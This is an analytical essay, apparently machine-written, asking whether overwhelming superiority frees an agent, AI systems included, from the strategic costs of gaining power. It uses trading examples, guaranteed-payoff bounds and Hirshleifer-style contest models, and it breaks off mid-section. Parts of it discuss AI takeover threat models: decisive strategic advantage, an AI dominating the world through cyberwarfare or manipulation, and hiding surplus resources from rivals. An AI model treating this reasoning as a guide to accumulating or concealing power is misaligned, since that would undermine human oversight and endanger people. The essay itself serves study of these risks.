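# Does Overwhelming Superiority Remove the Strategic Costs of Power?

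## The claim and the ideas behind it

Money, soldiers and better technology usually make their owner better off. But sometimes they make their owner worse off, because other people see them and respond by arming, raising their prices, seeking allies or attacking before it is too late. The *strategic cost of power* is the loss an agent suffers because others respond to its having more resources. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, firms, states and AI systems.

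A numerical example with two traders shows the effect. Economists trace it to *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974). Alice owns 20 units of one good, x, and Bob owns 10 units of another, y. They have the same tastes and both want a mix of the two goods. Both take the market price as given rather than holding goods back to move it. When supply and demand balance, Alice has traded 16 units of x for 2 of y, which leaves her with 4 of x and 2 of y. If she instead throws away half of her stock before the market opens, the goods trade one for one and she ends up with 5 of each, more of both than before. Doubling her stock from 10 units to 20 would therefore leave her worse off.

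Alice's problem is that she needs Bob, who owns all the y. If she could simply take it, his terms would not matter to her, and she would be better off with 20 units than with 10. The *threshold claim* generalizes this idea. It holds that an agent among rough equals can lose by growing stronger, but that these strategic costs of power vanish once its superiority over all its rivals is overwhelming.

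Among writers on AI, the philosopher Tarsney comes closest to stating the claim, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent values, if it maximizes expected utility (the average of how much it values the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), it can never do better than to have absolute power, and power just short of absolute is nearly as attractive. In a world of many strong parties, by contrast, Tarsney expects the pursuit of power to carry great risks and to close off some good options, such as a quiet private life. The result about absolute power concerns the value of the end state, while the threshold claim is wider and covers every further gain above a certain level.

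According to a well-known argument about AI risk, resources would raise the chances of success for a very wide range of final goals, and a system with an unbounded goal, one for which more is always better, would never have enough resources. Thorstad (2026) quotes the first part of this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Strategic costs are an obvious exception to the argument. The threshold claim matters because, if true, it would remove that exception for the systems that worry people most.

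### One agent alone, and one among others

Take a farmer alone on an island who finds a second field. The farmer can plant it or ignore it, and so cannot be worse off for having it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the general reason in one line of mathematics. Let A be the set of plans open to an agent before it gains resources, B the set open to it afterwards, and V(p) the expected value of following plan p. If every plan in A is also in B, then

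max V(p) over B ≥ max V(p) over A.

If a long list includes everything on a shorter one, its best item is at least as good as the shorter list's best item. The added items may all be worse, so this result rules out a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain.

Every old plan stays on the new list because the agent is free to discard what it has gained. Someone with 20 units can throw away 10 and then do anything that someone with 10 can do. Economists call this *free disposal*, and it does not always hold. For example, a power company that cannot cheaply shut down a large plant will sometimes pay customers to take its electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki add further conditions. The environment and the agent's goal must stay the same, and the old options must keep their values and cost nothing extra. They point out that real acquisition can take time, change the environment or "provoke responses".

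Those conditions fail most often because of other people. A small state with a small army may be able to live quietly beside its neighbours. After it builds a large army, it still nominally has that option, but the option's value has changed because the neighbours can see the army and may not leave the state in peace. Scrapping the new weapons would help only if the neighbours noticed, and believed the weapons were gone for good, before they acted. Alice's sacrifice worked because she made it before the trading began.

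The same contrast holds for information. As the online course Game Theory 101 explains, a lone decision-maker never loses by knowing more, since useless knowledge can be ignored, while a player with strategic opponents may prefer to know less. For example, buyers who would gamble on a used car grow wary when they learn that the seller has inspected it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that the usual demonstration compares equilibria of two different games, where an equilibrium is a pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and gave a single player more precise information, that player could not end up worse off in equilibrium. This suggests that the harm comes from what others know about the player and how they respond, rather than from the player's own knowledge.

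Others also need a reason to respond. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the order without taking power from anyone else. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### How rivals respond

Rivals may fight harder. The poorer side in a conflict often has more to gain from fighting over existing wealth than from producing more, so it puts a larger share of its resources into the fight. This shrinks the richer side's advantage, a result the economist Jack Hirshleifer named the *paradox of power*.

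Rivals may also ally. Three states of equal strength have no obvious common enemy. If one grows until it holds 40 percent of their combined strength and the others hold 30 percent each, its growth gives the two weaker states a reason to ally, and together they are stronger than it is. Arming or allying to check the strongest party is called *balancing*.

A rival that expects to be weaker later may also choose to fight now, which is called a *preventive attack*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts going back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, have treated uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power as a cause of war. The shift need not be real. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States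 may rise if its adversaries merely perceive American AI development as a severe enough threat.

### What counts as overwhelming

An agent's payoff is *monotone* in its resources if it never falls as the resources grow, though it may stay flat, even forever. Monotonicity therefore means that more is never worse, which is a weaker claim than that more is always better. People who defend the threshold claim sometimes treat the first as if it implied the second.

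*Rough parity* is a distribution of strength in which rivals, alone or allied, have a real chance of winning. The definition includes alliances because a state twice as strong as each of three neighbours would face a force half again as large as its own if the three combined.

*Overwhelming superiority* is strength so great that no response by rivals, alone or allied, changes the outcome much. The definition depends on what rivals can still do, not on a set ratio of soldiers or money. In the wide middle ground between rough parity and overwhelming superiority, the strong side is nearly certain to win, but the weak side can still inflict heavy losses.

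Writing on AI uses the related term *decisive strategic advantage*, or DSA, which comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala 2018) quotes the definition of a DSA as an advantage, in technology or in anything else, that is "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Other writers also apply the term to states and companies. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the agent's surroundings. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

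Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how much harm the agent would suffer in achieving domination. Later definitions tend to be more specific about this. Patell and Guest describe a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They add that between nuclear powers, this would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to below disastrous levels, and they are not at all sure that anyone could do it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, goes further and counts only advantages that the holder might plausibly be willing to use. Both definitions bring the term closer to overwhelming superiority, since neither would include a country that could conquer the world only by losing its own cities.

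A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is easy to confuse with a lead in resources. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a thread in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants gave examples of each without the other. One cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down large empires, as a DSA held by the side with far fewer people. Others replied that disease and local allies explained much of the Spanish success. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought an economically dominant firm was much likelier to lose many of its productive assets to confiscation by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Such a firm would have a very large lead in resources but no DSA, and its losses would be a clear example of a strategic cost of power.

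A lead in capability is not the same as a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might give its owner a DSA over competitors who have only today's systems, but not over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind. Even a long lead may not last, because a well-equipped state could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. However, Sotala notes that an AI would not need to surpass humans in every domain to take over the world. A few "crucial capabilities" might be enough, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, and how much of each it would need depends on the defences it meets.

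To widen the study of AI risk, Sotala also introduced a weaker notion, the *major strategic advantage*, which is a level of advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Sotala (2019) argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that focusing only on DSA may be unwise, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. But an agent with only a major strategic advantage may be well short of the threshold at which power stops having strategic costs, because being able to do enormous harm doesn't protect it from being harmed. For example, an AI that killed most of humanity would have held a major strategic advantage even if its enemies' response destroyed it.

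### The argument

The argument for the threshold claim runs in four steps, three premises and the conclusion drawn from them.

1. Strategic costs work through others' responses. If nobody changes their behaviour, extra resources that the agent is free to discard do it no harm.
2. A response costs the agent something only if it can change the outcome.
3. Enough superiority leaves rivals no such response.
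4. So beyond that point more resources never leave the agent worse off.

"Outcome" has to mean everything the agent cares about, not just who wins. Rivals who lose a war but destroy three of the winner's cities have changed the outcome. The third premise also describes an agent that is already past the threshold and stays there. It does not cover the period before the agent reaches the threshold, when rivals may still be strong enough to stop its rise.

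A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let u(r, b) be the agent's payoff when it holds resources r and the others behave in way b, and let b(r) be how they behave when they face an agent with resources r. If the agent's resources grow from r to r′, its payoff changes by

[u(r′, b(r)) − u(r, b(r))] + [u(r′, b(r′)) − u(r′, b(r))].

The first bracket is the direct effect, which is what the new resources would bring if everyone else carried on as before. It can't be negative under free disposal, because unwanted resources can simply be discarded. The second bracket is the effect of the others' response, and this is where strategic costs appear. In Alice's case, r is 10 units and r′ is 20. If Bob had gone on trading one for one, and if her taste for an even mix did not change with wealth, the extra units would have taken her from 5 of each good to 10 of each. The new price instead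 left her with 4 of one and 2 of the other, which is less of both goods than she had before the extra units.

The first premise implies that any loss from growing stronger must come from the second bracket. The second and third premises make that bracket zero for an agent that is superior enough, because the agent's payoff no longer depends on what the others do. That leaves only the direct effect, which is never negative.

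## When more resources can no longer hurt: an exact condition

Under the definition of overwhelming superiority, no response by rivals changes the outcome *much*, but rivals may still be able to change it a little. How much an agent with this superiority can lose by growing depends on the best result it could have had before it grew and the worst result that others can force on it afterwards.

### The guaranteed payoff

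A player's *guaranteed payoff* is the highest average payoff it can secure whatever the other players do. Textbooks call this the maxmin value or the security level. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) explains it by imagining that the player commits to a strategy, and that everyone else sees it and then does whatever hurts the player most. The guaranteed payoff is what the player gets from the strategy that does best against this response. A player who uses that strategy doesn't have to guess whether the others are rational, spiteful or confused.

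The game of Chicken shows how far the guarantee can lie below the best possible result. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version from the lecture notes *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, both drivers get 0 if they crash and 100 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 101. Each driver can therefore guarantee a payoff of 1 by swerving, since going straight could bring 0, but the best possible payoff is 101.

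### The derivation

Let s(r) be the agent's guaranteed payoff when it holds resources r, and let M(r) be the best payoff it could possibly get with r. Let v(r) be its payoff in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. This payoff can't be lower than s(r). If it were, the agent would switch to its safe strategy and get at least s(r), so the original pattern of play would not have been an equilibrium. And v(r) can't be higher than M(r), because nothing is. So

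s(r) ≤ v(r) ≤ M(r).

Now let the agent's resources grow from r to r′. Before the change it got at most M(r), and afterwards it gets at least s(r′). Its loss therefore has a ceiling:

v(r) − v(r′) ≤ M(r) − s(r′).

If s(r′) is at least as large as M(r), the ceiling is zero or less and the growth cannot hurt.

Many games have several equilibria, and the ceiling holds for any equilibrium before the change and any equilibrium after it. It also holds when the other players form alliances, because the guaranteed payoff allows for anything they might do, including a perfectly coordinated attack by all of them. Leaving out alliances would be a serious gap in a claim about power, since a Nash equilibrium may be unstable if groups of players act together, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*.

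Chicken also shows that a loss can reach the ceiling. Suppose the others always swerve, so a driver gets 101 each time. The driver then buys a flashier car, which changes none of the payoffs, but the others take offence and start going straight. The driver's best reply is now to swerve, for a payoff of 1. Both patterns are equilibria, and the driver's loss of 100 equals the ceiling, M(r) − s(r′).

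The ceiling M(r) is usually too pessimistic because it includes outcomes in which rivals hand everything over. A fairer ceiling is the agent's highest equilibrium payoff with r. The floor can also be higher than s(r′). *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* proves that a player's equilibrium payoff is never less than what the player could secure by knowing in advance what the others will do. In one of the paper's examples, a player can guarantee 3 by choosing blind without randomizing, but 4 by seeing the opponent's choice first. Either refinement makes the condition easier to meet.

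### Bounded and unbounded goals

Suppose first that the agent's payoffs run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Tarsney uses this scale, which works whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite. If the agent can guarantee itself 0.99 after growing, the growth can't have lowered its payoff by more than 0.01, since the payoff was at most 1 before. Small losses can't add up over many rounds of growth either, because the payoff stays at 0.99 or above as long as the guarantee does.

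This falls just short of the threshold claim, because a loss of up to 0.01 is still possible. Whether that loss is trivial depends on what 0 and 1 represent. If 0 is the agent's destruction and 1 is everything it could want, then losing 0.01 is as bad as a one percent chance of falling from 1 to 0, which many people would give up a lot to avoid.

Suppose instead that the agent's goals are unbounded and its best possible payoff equals its resources, M(r) = r. If rivals can destroy at most one percent of those resources, the agent is sure of at least s(r) = 0.99r. Growth from r to r′ is then certain to be harmless if 0.99r′ ≥ r, which means a gain of about 1.01 percent or more. A smaller gain might hurt. An agent with 100 units might get the full 100 because its rivals leave it alone. If it grows to 100.5 and they turn on it, its payoff could fall to 99.495. But at 102 units it is sure of at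 least 100.98, which is more than it could get with 100.

The possible loss grows with the agent's resources. A gain of half a percent could leave an agent with 100 units about half a unit worse off, and an agent with a million units about 5,050 units worse off. However rich the agent becomes, it still needs a gain of about one percent to be safe. If rivals could instead destroy only a fixed amount, say 10 units, any gain of at least 10 units would be harmless, and those 10 units would be a shrinking share of what the agent owned as it grew.

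For *every* gain to be harmless, however small, the condition has to hold even when r′ is only just above r. If payoffs change smoothly with resources, this requires s(r) = M(r), which means that nothing the others do affects a well-prepared agent's payoff. This is the argument's third premise taken literally, and hardly any real agent would satisfy it. The more useful version is that an agent whose guaranteed payoff is close to its best payoff can lose only a little by growing, and can't lose anything if it grows enough.

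### Why a large lead may not be enough

The condition concerns what an agent can guarantee, and a lead in resources may not change that. Alice, the trader in Aumann and Peleg's example, was worse off with 20 units of x than with 10 when Bob had 10 units of y. One utility function that fits these numbers is −(1/x² + 1/y²). With this function, doubling Alice's stock again to 40 units would leave her with about 2.4 units of x and 0.6 of y after trading, which is worse still. She would start with four times as many units as Bob, but he could still refuse to trade. She would then have no y, which is the worst possible outcome for her however much x she has.

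A state can also win a war and end up worse off than before. Suppose a state has vast armies and its rival has a small army and a few nuclear missiles. The state values its present situation at 90, a conquest without retaliation at 100 and the loss of several cities at 40. It would certainly win a war, but if it can't stop the missiles, its guaranteed payoff is 40, even if it doubles its army. The ceiling on what the state could lose by arming is then 100 − 40 = 60.

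The actual loss would probably be much smaller. If the larger army frightens the rival into putting its weapons on a hair trigger, and this creates a five percent chance of an accidental launch, the state's expected payoff falls from 90 to 87.5. That loss is still a strategic cost of power, even though the state is certain to win any war. An effective missile shield might raise the state's guaranteed payoff more than another million soldiers would, because it would limit the harm the rival can still do.

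### When growth is harmless without the guarantee

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that doesn't meet it won't necessarily lose by growing. The clearest proof comes from *strictly competitive* games, which are two-player games where any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* prove that every equilibrium of such a game gives each player exactly its guaranteed payoff.

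Extra resources therefore do no harm in these games, even between exact equals. A lone farmer can't lose by finding a second field, and the same reasoning applies to guaranteed payoffs. If the agent keeps all its old strategies, with the same results against each response, and its rival gains no new responses, then the agent's guaranteed payoff can't fall. The equilibrium payoff equals the guaranteed one, so it can't fall either. The rival was already trying to minimize the agent's payoff, so the agent's growth gives the rival no reason to act more harmfully.

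Strategic costs therefore require two sides of similar strength and either something both could lose, such as trade or undamaged cities, or a third party who might change sides. In a related exercise, Osborne and Rubinstein ask the reader to show that raising one of a player's payoffs can't make that player worse off in equilibrium if the game is strictly competitive, but can in other games.

This can happen in another of their exercises. Two people compete for a prize worth 1, and each can fight or yield. If only one fights, the fighter takes the prize. If both yield, they split it, and if both fight, neither gets it and each suffers a loss. In one equilibrium, both players mix fighting and yielding. A player whose own loss from a fight is c then gets an expected payoff of c/(1 + 2c), so a player who would lose more from a fight does better.

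Armour would therefore leave the player worse off in this equilibrium. If it cuts the player's loss when the rival fights back from 2 to 0.5, the player's payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.25. This is because an armoured player is harder to deter, so the rival must fight half the time, rather than a fifth of the time, to keep the player indifferent between fighting and yielding. But if the armour is good enough that the player comes out 0.2 ahead even when the rival fights back, fighting is the player's best choice whatever the rival does. The rival's best reply is then to yield, and the player gets the whole prize.

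The player's payoff falls as the armour improves and then jumps to 1, which roughly fits the threshold claim. But the sufficient condition fails, because the guaranteed payoff is only 0.2, far below the 1 that the player might have had with worse armour. The rival could still lower the player's payoff by fighting, though it would hurt itself by doing so. The pattern depends on which equilibrium is played. With ordinary armour the game has two other equilibria, in each of which one particular player always yields, and there better armour makes no difference until fighting becomes profitable in itself.

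### Hiding or destroying the surplus

An agent can also avoid the costs of power without being powerful. Suppose its resources grow from r to r′, and it can publicly and permanently discard the gain before anyone responds. It can then return to r and face the same situation as before. If the others also behave as they did before, it never has to accept less than v(r). Alice avoids the costs this way when she throws away 10 units before the market opens, even though she has no power over Bob.

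Free disposal protects an agent less if it can discard resources only after its rivals have acted. The agent can then avoid the direct harm of having extra resources, but not its rivals' response to them. Some gains, such as knowledge, are also hard to discard at any time. If a state publicly scraps a weapon, its engineers will still know how to build another.

Alice can do better by hiding her surplus than by destroying or selling it. If she hides 10 units of x and trades 5 of the other 10 for 5 units of y, as if those 10 were all she had, she ends up with 15 units of x and 5 of y. In the earlier notation, Bob's behaviour stays at b(r) while her resources rise to r′, so the response effect is zero and only the direct effect remains.

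Concealment fails if others suspect it. A rival that believes a hidden army exists will respond to it without seeing it, and an agent that is hiding nothing may then suffer the same response. Some resources are also useless while hidden. Alice can eat from her cellar in private, but a state can't deter an attack with an army its enemies don't know about.

### Never worse, better, and worth the price

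Even when growth can't hurt, the agent may have no reason to grow, because its payoff may not rise. The extra resources are worth acquiring only if v(r′) − v(r) > k, where k is everything the agent gives up to get them, measured in payoff.

With a bounded goal, the guarantee that protects the agent also leaves it little to gain. An agent guaranteed a payoff of 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1 can gain at most 0.01 from more resources. If the effort or danger of acquiring them is equivalent to a loss of 0.02, the agent should not acquire them, even though owning them would be almost harmless.

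An agent with an unbounded goal can justify giving up much more to grow. In the example where rivals can destroy one percent of everything, an agent that doubles its holdings from 100 to 200 is sure to have at least 198 afterwards, compared with at most 100 before. It gains at least 98, so doubling is worthwhile if it means giving up less than that. Growing from 100 to 102 is equally safe from strategic costs, but the certain gain is only 0.98, and giving up one unit to get it could wipe it out.

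The quantity k includes any losses that rivals can inflict on the agent before it holds r′, even if they could not harm it afterwards.

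## Fights between a strong and a weak side

Economists study conflict with *contest models*, in which each side chooses how hard to fight, and those choices together determine who gets what. These models show how hard a weak side will resist a growing rival and how much that resistance hurts the rival. The simplest have only two sides, so no one else can help the weak side.

### Contest functions and decisiveness

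A *contest success function* turns fighting efforts into results. It gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of whatever the two are fighting over. Effort can mean soldiers and weapons, but also lawyers or campaign money. If F1 and F2 are the efforts of the two sides, the most common function gives side 1

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m).

This is called the *ratio form* because only the ratio of the efforts matters. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the conflict, or how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in results. A side that fights twice as hard as its rival gets 59 percent when m is ½, 67 percent when m is 1, 80 percent when m is 2 and 94 percent when m is 4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that luck has less effect on who wins when m is higher.

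They also knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from data on real conflicts. The choice therefore rests mostly on plausibility, and a result that holds under several functions is more trustworthy than one that depends on a particular formula.

### The paradox of power

The paradox of power, the tendency of poorer sides to gain on richer ones by fighting harder, comes from a model that Hirshleifer (1991) set out in *The Paradox of Power*. Side 1 has resources R1 and side 2 has R2. Each divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the contest function divides the pool between them. In the simplest version, production is additive, so one unit of productive effort by either side adds one unit to the pool. The pool is then

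I = R1 + R2 − F1 − F2,

and side 1's income is p1 × I.

Suppose side 1 moves one more unit from producing to fighting. The pool shrinks by one unit, of which side 1 would have received p1. In return, its share of the pool rises by m × p1 × p2 / F1. The gain and the loss balance when F1 = m × p2 × I. The same reasoning for side 2 gives F2 = m × p1 × I, and dividing one equation by the other gives

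F1 / F2 = p2 / p1.

If side 1 fought harder than side 2, the left side of this equation would be above 1 and the right side below 1, which is impossible. The two sides must therefore fight equally hard, however unequal their resources. Each gets half the pool, and solving for the effort and the income gives

F1 = F2 = m/(m + 1) × (R1 + R2)/2,
income of each side = 1/(m + 1) × (R1 + R2)/2.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the same formulas. When m is 1, the two sides together spend half of everything they own on fighting and split what remains.

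This works only if the weak side can afford the effort. Setting F2 no larger than R2 gives the condition

R1 / R2 ≤ (m + 2)/m,

which is a ratio of 3 to 1 when m is 1 and 2 to 1 when m is 2. Beyond that ratio the weak side spends everything on fighting and produces nothing.

Suppose m is 1, the weak side has 1 unit, and the strong side has R1 units, where R1 is at least 3. The strong side's best fighting effort is then F1 = √(1 + R1) − 1. Its income is F1², and the weak side's income is F1.

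| Strong side's resources | Strong side's fighting effort | Strong side's income | Weak side's income | Share of its resources the strong side loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 99 | 9 | 81 | 9 | 18% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 9,801 | 99 | 2% |

The strong side's income rises from each row to the next, and the formulas show that it also rises with every extra unit in between. The paradox of power is therefore about the strong side's income relative to its rival's. A side with 8 times its rival's resources has only twice its rival's income, but that income is still higher than it was with 3 units.

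As the strong side grows, its loss falls from two thirds of its resources to 2 percent, but rises from 2 units to 198. The strong side spends half of this loss on fighting, and the weak side takes the other half. An agent that cares about the fraction of its resources it keeps would regard the conflict as almost over at 9,999 to 1. An agent that counts units would see a larger loss than ever, though its resources have grown by more than the loss has.

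### Where the weak side runs out of responses

The weak side's response can reduce the strong side's gain from growth even when the strong side's income rises. Suppose both sides start with 1 unit and m is 1. Each spends half a unit on fighting and has an income of 0.5. Side 1 then grows to 3 units. If side 2 kept spending half a unit, side 1 could raise its income to about 1.67, so the direct effect of growth is a gain of 1.17. But side 2 doubles its fighting effort, and side 1 ends up with an income of only 1. The lost 0.67 is a strategic cost of power, even though side 1 gains overall.

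Once the ratio reaches exactly 3 to 1, further growth has no strategic cost for the strong side, because the weak side already spends everything it has on fighting and cannot respond. Below that ratio, each extra unit raises the strong side's income by 0.25 units. The gain is 0.5 just above it and 0.99 at 9,999 to 1. At 3 to 1 and above, the strong side's income is also its guaranteed payoff, because the weak side is already doing the most damage it can.

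The model thus contains a version of the threshold claim, but its threshold of 3 to 1 is far below what most people would call overwhelming. At that ratio the weak side's resistance stops increasing, so further growth by the strong side provokes no additional resistance. The strong side still loses two thirds of its resources at 3 to 1, and it continues to lose some to the existing resistance at every ratio.

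Conflict can narrow the gap between the two sides even when decisiveness is high. Hirshleifer wrote that the richer side gains relatively only when decisiveness is high enough, and the algebra of the additive model confirms this. The critical value of the decisiveness parameter m is 3, and at or below it the ratio of incomes never exceeds the ratio of resources. If m is 4 and the strong side has 10.5 times the weak side's resources, it ends up with 16 times the weak side's income, so conflict widens the gap. But if it has 787.5 times the resources, it ends up with only 625 times the income, so the weak side gains relatively. The strong side's own income rises with its resources at every value of m.

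A side can also be stronger because it is better at producing, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that its share of the pool can fall as it becomes more productive. Suppose two sides have 1 unit each, m equals 1, and side 1 becomes four times as productive. Side 1 now gives up four times as much output for every unit it puts into fighting, so it fights less, and its share of the pool falls from a half to a third. Its income still rises from 0.5 to 0.83, but its rival's rises from 0.5 to 1.67, so the more productive side ends up poorer than its rival.

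These results depend heavily on the common pool. A weak side with 1 unit of resources collects 99 units a year from a rival with 9,999 because everything the rival produces is open to capture, but most rich countries can put most of their wealth out of a poor neighbour's reach. The strong side in the model also cannot disarm the weak side or end the fight for good, although a real power with such an advantage would probably try to. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the two sides' incomes need not be equal when extra productive effort brings diminishing returns.

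People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested it in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects, who either kept the same partner throughout or were randomly given a new one each round. The subjects' choices fitted the game's Nash equilibrium far better than the cooperative outcome, in which both sides fight less and the pair earns more in total, though there was some drift towards cooperation. The drift was stronger between fixed partners and had grown by the sixteenth round, which suggests that people who meet repeatedly can learn to fight less. The results also supported the paradox of power.

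Such an experiment tests whether people arm as the theory predicts once the experimenter has set the contest function, but it cannot show which function describes a war. *War and Conflict in Economics*, a review of the wider literature, finds that laboratory and field data often confirm the basic predictions of conflict models but also challenge the way economists usually build those models.

### Fighting over a fixed prize

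Rivals often fight over something neither of them produced, such as an oil field or a stretch of coast. Mesterton-Gibbons's lecture notes, *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, work through this case with m equal to 1. Two nations compete for a prize of fixed value, and each nation's payoff is its chance of winning times the prize's value, minus what it spends on the fight.

If both nations fight equally well and can afford it, each spends a quarter of the prize's value. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to come out ahead by a quarter of the prize, and the other half goes into fighting. The richer nation's extra wealth neither raises nor lowers its payoff, even if it is a thousand times as rich as its rival, because neither side wants to spend more than a quarter of the prize's value.

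Wealth matters only when the poorer nation can't afford to spend a quarter of the prize's value. It then spends everything it has, and the less it has, the better the richer nation does. If the poorer nation's resources are worth 1 percent of the prize, the richer one expects to gain 81 percent of the prize after costs. If they are worth 0.01 percent, it expects about 98 percent. The richer nation needs only enough wealth to pay for its own effort, which is about 9 percent of the prize in the first case and 1 percent in the second. Having more than that doesn't raise its payoff, but making its rival poorer raises it a good deal.

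Skill works differently. Let λ be the advantage of side 1's troops, so that one unit of its effort counts for as much as λ units of its rival's. If both sides can afford the fight, side 1's payoff is

(λ/(1 + λ))² × the prize.

Side 1 keeps 25 percent of the prize when λ is 1, about 83 percent when λ is 10 and about 98 percent when λ is 100. Its share rises without a sharp threshold and never quite reaches 100 percent.

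As a side grows stronger, its rival spends more until the two are equally effective, and less after that. Each side spends λ/(1 + λ)² of the prize, which is largest when λ is 1. If a side's troops improve from a tenth as effective as its rival's to equally effective, the rival's spending triples, from about 8 percent of the prize to 25 percent. If the troops then become ten times as effective, the rival's spending falls back to about 8 percent, because its chance of winning is too small to justify a large effort.

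The two models therefore give different predictions for a badly outmatched side. In Hirshleifer's model, it spends everything on fighting because it can live off what its rival produces, while in the fixed-prize model with unequal skill, it puts little effort into fighting.

### When the weak side gives up

Neither model allows the weak side to stop fighting. Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent with a single soldier, so even a hopeless side sends a few soldiers. Complete mutual disarmament is also unstable, because either side could then seize the whole prize with a tiny force. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw, since peace and surrender both occur in reality.

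He proposed a *difference form*, in which the result depends on how many more units of effort one side commits than the other:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F2 − F1))).

The constant k plays a similar role to decisiveness. Under the difference form, 100 soldiers facing 200 have the same odds as 1,100 facing 1,200, while under the ratio form they have the same odds as 1,000 facing 2,000. The difference form also lets a side that commits nothing keep something, which Hirshleifer found realistic because even an unopposed conqueror has to find and extract the spoils. He expected the ratio form to suit open battlefields where both sides are well informed, and the difference form to suit wars with hiding places, poor information and tired victors.

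Peace is now possible. If k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side, neither gains by arming, and each has an expected payoff of 50. One side may also submit. In Hirshleifer's second example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, and the other commits nothing. The first side wins 93 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 307, while the second has an expected payoff of 6.7.

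Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out what happens in the cases Hirshleifer left open. A side counts as strong in this analysis if it values the prize highly, fights effectively or can fight cheaply. The size of its treasury plays no part. For every combination of strengths there is exactly one equilibrium, and it takes one of four forms:

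- In *peace*, neither side has enough at stake to arm.
- In *submission*, only the strong side arms.
- In *insurgency*, the strong side keeps a fixed force in the field. The weak side usually does nothing but occasionally attacks with a larger force.
- In *war*, both sides vary their efforts unpredictably.

For any given strength of the strong side above the peace level, the weak side submits without fighting if its own strength is at or below a certain level. This is closer to a sharp threshold than anything in the skill model. Crossing it can also substantially raise the strong side's payoff. Suppose two sides are at peace over a prize worth 100 to each, with k at 0.04, and one side's troops become four times as effective. The other side submits, and the stronger side's expected payoff, net of the cost of its forces, rises from 50 to about 77. The weaker side has no army before or after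 the change, so no response from it offsets the gain.

The weaker side is in a much worse position if it tries to grow. If the weak side's troops become 50 percent more effective in Hirshleifer's example of submission, Ewerhart's formulas give an insurgency instead. The weak side attacks about 19 percent of the time, and the strong side raises its commitment from 66 units to 79 to keep it in check. As a result, the weak side's expected payoff falls from 6.7 to 4.0, even though its army has improved and nothing else about it has changed. The strong side's payoff also falls, from 307 to 249.

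This is a strategic cost of power in the full sense, because the side that grew ends up worse off. It falls on a side that is still far behind but has grown just enough to worry the stronger one. Hirshleifer's production model and the fixed-prize model contain no such case, so whether growth can hurt in a two-sided fight depends partly on the contest function. The threshold claim holds up fairly well in all these models, because the loss, where it occurs, comes only below superiority.

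Ewerhart finds that better weapons can turn war into submission when one side alone makes a large enough advance, but can turn peace into war when the advances are open to both sides. Cheaper weapons for the weaker side can turn submission into insurgency and then into war, so this kind of dominance can end even if the dominant side does not weaken.

Ewerhart also considers contests in which luck plays almost no part. The stronger side's payoff then approaches the difference between the two sides' strengths, and the weaker side's approaches zero. If the prize is worth 100 to both, equals end up with nothing, because they spend on average as much as they win. A side ten times as effective as its rival gets about 90, and a side a hundred times as effective gets about 99. In the lecture notes' skill model, where luck plays a larger part, the payoffs in these three cases are 25, 83 and 98. Weapons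 that make the outcome depend less on luck therefore hurt equals but slightly help a side that is already far ahead.

### What a battle costs the winner

The payoffs so far count the effort each side commits, but not how many of its soldiers survive. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for this in 1916. They leave out luck, and as Hirshleifer notes, the larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, always wins, which makes them the extreme case of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. The winner's losses depend on how the two sides kill each other.

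Suppose first that every soldier can see and aim at the enemy. The losses each side suffers per minute are then proportional to the number of enemy soldiers still shooting:
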